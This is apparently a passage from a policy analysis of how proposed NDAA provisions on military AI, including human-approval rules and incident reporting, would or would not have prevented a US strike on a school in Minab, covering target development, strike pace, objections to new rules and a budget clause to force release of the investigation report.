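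The provisions address the hurried target list less than any other failure. None of them limits how many targets staff may add in a day or sets a minimum time for checking each one. Under section 1647, the Pentagon could put software that proposes targets in the tier requiring more human judgment, which might slow targeting down. But the Pentagon would make that choice, under a president who reportedly wanted a bigger assault. Schiff's bill would name a commander answerable for each engagement "or class of engagements", so one commander could be answerable for several hundred targets without having looked closely at any of them.

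### Why human approval would not have been enough

If section 1647 had been law on the morning of 28 February, an officer could still have approved the strike after reading a file that described the building in Minab as a naval facility, gave its coordinates and proposed using a Tomahawk.

The officer who approved the strike could have refused, so the requirement that a person be able to intervene was met. The officer also considered the law, and the attack looked legal because a naval facility is a lawful target and the file gave no reason to expect children. A second officer reading the same file would probably have approved it too, so requiring more signatures helps only if one signer knows something the others don't.

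The remaining requirement is to understand the weapon's operational context. If "context" includes what currently stands at the target, the officer did not understand it, and the strike would have broken the rule. If it means only how the missile and the software behave and the conditions they were built for, a well-trained officer could meet the requirement without seeing a picture of the school. The Pentagon would probably prefer this narrower reading, which is easier to satisfy. Congress could settle the matter by adding a sentence, such as one requiring the person who approves an attack on a fixed site to confirm that someone has examined a recent image of it.

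Just Security finds that none of the Senate bills comprehensively defines meaningful human control or specifies how much time, information and independence an operator needs. Independence would have mattered most at Minab, because everything in the target file may have come from a single old entry.

If a person already made the final decision at Minab, a law requiring human approval would not have prevented the strike. It would still give investigators a name to start with.

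### What the bills leave out

Just Security identifies three gaps that bear directly on the school.

None of the Senate bills systematically requires the Pentagon to assess how an AI system might harm civilians before using it. None requires a review after a strike to find out whether AI contributed to civilian deaths. The Pentagon already has procedures for much of this work under Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR), at least on paper, but the bills mostly don't connect them to its AI systems. Kelly's bill would protect a CHMR policy office in Washington by writing it into law, but it would not bring back the staff who map schools.

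Anyone assessing Maven could have asked the obvious question of what happens when the military's own records are wrong. If the answer was that an analyst would notice, they could then have asked how many analysts were left.

The second gap is the pace of strikes. Airwars counted 17,000 targets that the United States and Israel struck over 40 days, or about 425 a day, and called the pace "near unprecedented in modern conflict". On the first day, the United States reportedly had ten times as many targets as staff could process before Maven. American commanders say their AI tools let them act faster, but nobody has proved that AI made this pace possible.

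Limiting new fixed targets to the number that staff can check would make more sense than capping strikes per day. If staff could examine recent images of 300 fixed sites a day, only 300 could go on the target list each day, and a commander who wanted more would have to find more analysts. Neither NDAA includes such a limit. A cap on daily strikes would be a bad law because it would restrict commanders when an enemy was attacking them and would not protect a school already on the list.

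The bills also barely cover target development, the work of finding and describing possible targets before anyone decides to attack. Most focus on autonomous weapons and the final decision. The Senate bills don't clearly distinguish between using AI to sort satellite images that an analyst then checks, which carries little risk, and using it to nominate buildings for attack, which is riskier. For Minab this may be the most serious omission, because nearly everything that went wrong did so before anyone approved the strike.

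The House bill partly fills this gap, because section 1524 covers AI that materially influences decisions on the use of force, and the subcommittee specifically listed target development. That coverage is the best reason to keep the section in the final bill. But the section would need firmer requirements to be of much use, and it would apply to the software rather than to the databases that software uses.

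Just Security also notes that the Pentagon's AI-assisted killings may happen outside wars, where human rights law applies, and that the bills don't address the sale of these AI systems to other countries. Both complaints are reasonable, but neither has much to do with an American strike on a school during a war.

### The case against new rules

Bill Bender, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the service's former chief information officer, supports oversight of AI in planning but worries that controls could constrain it unnecessarily. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the challenge would be loosening the restrictions quickly enough as the technology improves.

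Any law that names a particular error rate or testing method could become outdated, since AI has been improving much faster than Congress legislates. This is less of a worry with the NDAA than with most laws, because Congress passes one every year and can correct last year's mistakes. The provisions also leave most technical details to the Pentagon, perhaps too many.

Other opponents of such rules care more about speed, whether under missile attack or in a war with China. Section 1647 addresses this concern by letting the Pentagon require different levels of judgment for different systems. It would be easier to defend if it also distinguished between a missile in flight and a building that has stood for decades.

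The lawmakers writing these rules also support military AI. Both versions of the NDAA encourage the Pentagon to adopt more of it, and an early House Armed Services Committee draft included both the incident-reporting program and a framework for deploying AI models rapidly.

Another objection is that the rules are unnecessary because the military already has to verify its targets and keep human judgment over autonomous weapons. If staff ignored the existing rules at Minab, they might ignore new ones too.

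The Minab strike looks more like a failure to follow procedures than a shortage of them, and a law that merely repeated them would add little. But the military can waive or rewrite its own procedures. A law could also require the software to block unchecked sites from going forward, which is harder to ignore than an instruction in a manual. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* argues that the NDAA should ensure the Pentagon meets its existing legal obligations as it develops AI, a more modest aim than creating new ones.

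Bryan Clark, a defense analyst at the Hudson Institute, describes a change that existing rules may not cover. Planning used to involve many people with different expertise, who checked one another along the way. AI may weigh the same considerations, but it is almost impossible to see how it reached its answer. Minab is an imperfect example, because people with every opportunity to check one another reportedly missed the school for years. It still suggests that rules for AI planning should preserve independent checks as well as the final approval.

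### Would any provision force out the Minab findings?

None of the AI provisions is designed to release the Minab report. The Senate's incident repository and the House's reporting program would help the Pentagon collect information about failures, but neither would require it to publish an investigation. The Pentagon could also argue that the strike doesn't belong in either one because the failure was in the records rather than the AI.

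The provision that comes closest to preventing another Minab is a clause in the Senate's draft, unrelated to AI, that would withhold most of Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon hands over the report. The clause would pressure the Pentagon but not compel it, since the Pentagon could accept the loss and keep the report. It could also recover the money by handing over classified details, which would leave the public no better informed.

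The clause might work better on a successor to Hegseth. Rosenberg and Rainey cite a Washington Post report from 2 December that Trump had asked allies who could replace Hegseth. A successor would have little reason to give up travel money to protect decisions made under Hegseth, though the president would still have his reasons for avoiding an admission.

Negotiators could turn the clause into a real disclosure requirement by naming the report the general submitted in April, setting a date for giving it to Congress, and requiring a public, unclassified version soon afterwards. They could do that without agreeing on anything about AI, and senators from both parties have said they want the full report.
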